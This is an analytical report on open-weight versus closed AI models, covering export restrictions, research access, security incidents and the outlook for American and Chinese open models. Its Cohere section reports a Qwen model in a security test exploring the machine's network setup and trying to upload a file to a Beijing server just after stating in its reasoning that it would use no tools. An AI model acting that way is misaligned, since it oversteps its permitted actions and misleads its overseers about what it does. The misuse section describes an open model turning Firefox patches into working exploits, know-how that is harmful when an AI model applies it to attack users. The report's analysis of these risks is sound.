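On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. 王 reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. Its other models kept running. The government lifted the restriction 18 days later, after Anthropic agreed to cooperate with official reviews of new models and report safety risks, but the department kept the power to impose it again.

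A company running downloaded weights on its own computers would have kept working through those 18 days. 王 calls this a major reason Harvey, Thomson Reuters and the coding company Cursor chose Chinese models, but the timing only partly supports this. Cursor launched its Kimi-based model in March, three months before the order. Thomson Reuters had probably chosen Qwen by June, since it spent months on recalibration before its August announcement. On OpenRouter, Chinese models had more than 30% of American companies' traffic every week from February onwards. The withdrawal probably strengthened a preference that companies already had because of cost and control.

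Having a model's weights does not protect a company from a legal ban on using it, either. In late July Senator Tom Cotton sent the Commerce Department a letter urging it to stop government contractors from using any Chinese model. He cited a report that almost 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, and warned of back doors in the weights. By early September the government had not acted on the letter. The telecoms company AT&T sends 40% of its internal AI queries to Nvidia's open models and says it uses no Chinese ones. Other companies that sell to the government may have to avoid Chinese models too.

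### What researchers need the weights for

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network as it processes text. They might record the values that appear when a model writes a false statement, change some of them and see whether the statement changes. They can't do this with a closed model unless the developer gives them special access. Researchers also need the weights to retrain a model freely, for example to test how easily someone could remove its safety training. With open weights, others can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

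Academic AI research already depends heavily on open weights. At the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones three to one, according to 凤凰网. Scientists in other fields released about 14,800 scientific models on Hugging Face from January to 20 November, up from 6,200 in the same period of 2025.

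Few of these researchers need a new flagship. Qwen3.8-Max requires at least eight data-centre chips, more than most university groups can afford to keep running, and a small model is enough to study many questions about how networks work. But closing the largest models stops outsiders from examining abilities or faults that only those models have.

Researchers need a model's training data as well as its weights to tell with certainty whether it derived an answer or reproduced one from that data. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, publishes its training data along with its models. In August it expanded a partnership with Hugging Face, roughly tripling its storage there to almost two petabytes and lifting the usual limits on download speed. Even Alibaba's most open releases give researchers much less.

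### Cohere's test of an open Qwen model

In October the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that an open Qwen model had tried to send data to China during a security test. Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, a task from Microsoft's CTI-REALM benchmark. The model looked through a temporary folder, searched for programs that can send files and inspected the machine's network configuration, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools, it tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba Cloud storage folder in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

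This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when Cohere reran the same prompt, the model wrote a normal rule. At that rate, a developer who made 1,000 calls a day would see it less than once every three months, while a company making a million calls a day might see it up to ten times a day. The rate could be quite different for other kinds of work.

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training, and researchers consulted by TechCrunch thought a leftover was more likely. For instance, if Alibaba trained the model on tasks that ended with an upload to its own cloud, the model might occasionally repeat that step where it doesn't belong. The word "secretly" in Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) suggests an intention that Cohere did not establish. Cohere also competes with Alibaba and sells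 companies private installations of its own models. Its co-founder Nick Frosst went beyond this one result when he said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (quoted in Constantin, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, 2026).

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* uses the incident to challenge the belief that data can't leave a company that runs the weights on its own servers. The warning is fair for agents, because although weights can't open a network connection by themselves, an agent program that carries out the model's commands can. A company that wants the privacy of a local model should therefore also block connections the agent doesn't need.

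Outsiders could have run much of this test on a hosted model, because an agent program on the customer's computer still carries out the commands and can log them. Follow-up is easier with the weights, because another laboratory can run exactly the same version hundreds of thousands of times without the developer's knowledge, look for the internal cause and try to train the behaviour away. Alibaba could quietly correct a hosted model before anyone repeated the test.

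### Misuse of published weights

A developer can't withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in a day, but Z.ai has no way to stop someone from using a copy of GLM-5.3 to attack computers.

Epoch AI tested how useful GLM-5.3 would be for attacking out-of-date copies of the Firefox browser. When developers fix a security flaw in Firefox, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. An attacker can then compare the old and new code to find the flaw and exploit it. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. A closed provider can refuse such requests or suspend the account, although attackers sometimes get around these controls.

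Defenders also benefit from models without such controls. When an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's security team tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models refused. The team completed the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, The AI Wire reports.

It is hard to say which effect is larger. The 6-to-7-month delay in cybersecurity gives defenders some time to use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without restrictions. Labs can also remove hacking material from the training data of models they plan to publish. Alibaba keeping one flagship closed does little to reduce the risk from attackers while other labs publish models that are as good at finding flaws.

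### American open models

American companies published more open models in 2026, but few very large ones of their own. In five of the first seven months, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion. 腾讯科技 names two exceptions, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and Inkling, a 952-billion-parameter model from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters were retrained, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. Users who can't use Chinese models for legal reasons would need to check whether an American model was based on one.

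Nvidia has the most reliable reason of any American company to keep publishing open models, because it earns its money from chips and every free model that runs well on them helps sell more. Nvidia and its competitor AMD each put more than 200 new models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, many of them adapted to their own hardware. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads by the end of November, according to 凤凰网.

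Meta has been less predictable. It kept its flagship closed in the first half of the year, then announced a return to open models on 10 August. It released the 30-billion-parameter Muse-Glimmer-30B under an Apache licence and promised to open its flagships gradually. Muse-Glimmer-30B has been downloaded 1.25 million times. Thinking Machines' smaller Inkling-2-Mini gained likes on Hugging Face faster than any earlier Western model, with 6,921 in 13 days. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B got more than 13,000 in its first month. Likes are a poor guide to lasting use, however, and only one model is among both the site's 25 most liked and its 25 most downloaded.

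OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, is now well behind. It scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, more than 4 points below Alibaba's open 35B model from April, which is less than a third the size. Interconnects thought gpt-oss was strong enough that America could again have the smartest open model in 2026, although it expected Qwen to remain the most widely used. Its prediction about Qwen has held up, but the smartest open models still come from China.

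Builders who have to avoid Chinese models can find a decent small model from Nvidia, Meta or Google, but their options are worse among the most capable open models. The research institute IFM released K2-Horizon, a 375-billion-parameter model, under an Apache licence on the same day that GLM-5.3 came out. Interconnects lists K2-Horizon at 37.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, almost 11 points below GLM-5.3.

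### Can builders rely on some lab staying open?

People who build on open models rely on a few companies that have no obligation to them. The Open Source Initiative points out that about 200 models account for almost half of all downloads on Hugging Face. The developers of those models can change their minds about publishing, as Meta did twice in one year. theCUBE Research warns Meta that an installed base is not permanent, and Llama's decline suggests that the same is true of Qwen's.

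Money is another source of uncertainty. Lee reports that in September the six leading Chinese developers together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic has a gross margin of 85% on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model. DeepSeek, whose running costs are unusually low, has a margin of 70% to 80% on open models, but Z.ai's is about 25%. A lab with thin margins may eventually decide that it can't afford to let other companies sell its best model.

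Hugging Face, where people get open models, could also change owners. On 3 September Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.9 billion, according to 王, and promised that anyone could still upload and download models. Regulators have not yet approved the purchase. People can move weights to another site fairly easily, so this is a smaller risk than the labs' own decisions about whether to release them.

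The opposing view is that competition will always lead some lab to keep releasing open models, because a lab that closes its model gives rivals a chance to win over its users. Events since April mostly support this. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on the day Alibaba launched Max-Preview. When Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, people could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba had also published a flagship in August, within weeks of a big open release by Moonshot.

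Competition protects people starting a new project better than those who have already built on one family of models. A company can switch to another hosted model in minutes, but if it has spent months retraining Qwen, it has to repeat much of that work on another base because its changes to Qwen's weights do not carry over. The owners of more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives therefore have a stronger interest in Alibaba's next release than benchmark scores suggest.

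Competition also works only while the labs decide independently. The strongest open models come from companies under one government, and strict Chinese export controls could stop several labs from publishing at the same time. An American ban could prevent many companies from using those models. The draft Chinese rules would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which makes a sudden stop less likely for now. If the Chinese labs did stop, Nvidia, Meta and Ai2 would still publish models, but builders would have to accept weaker ones at first.
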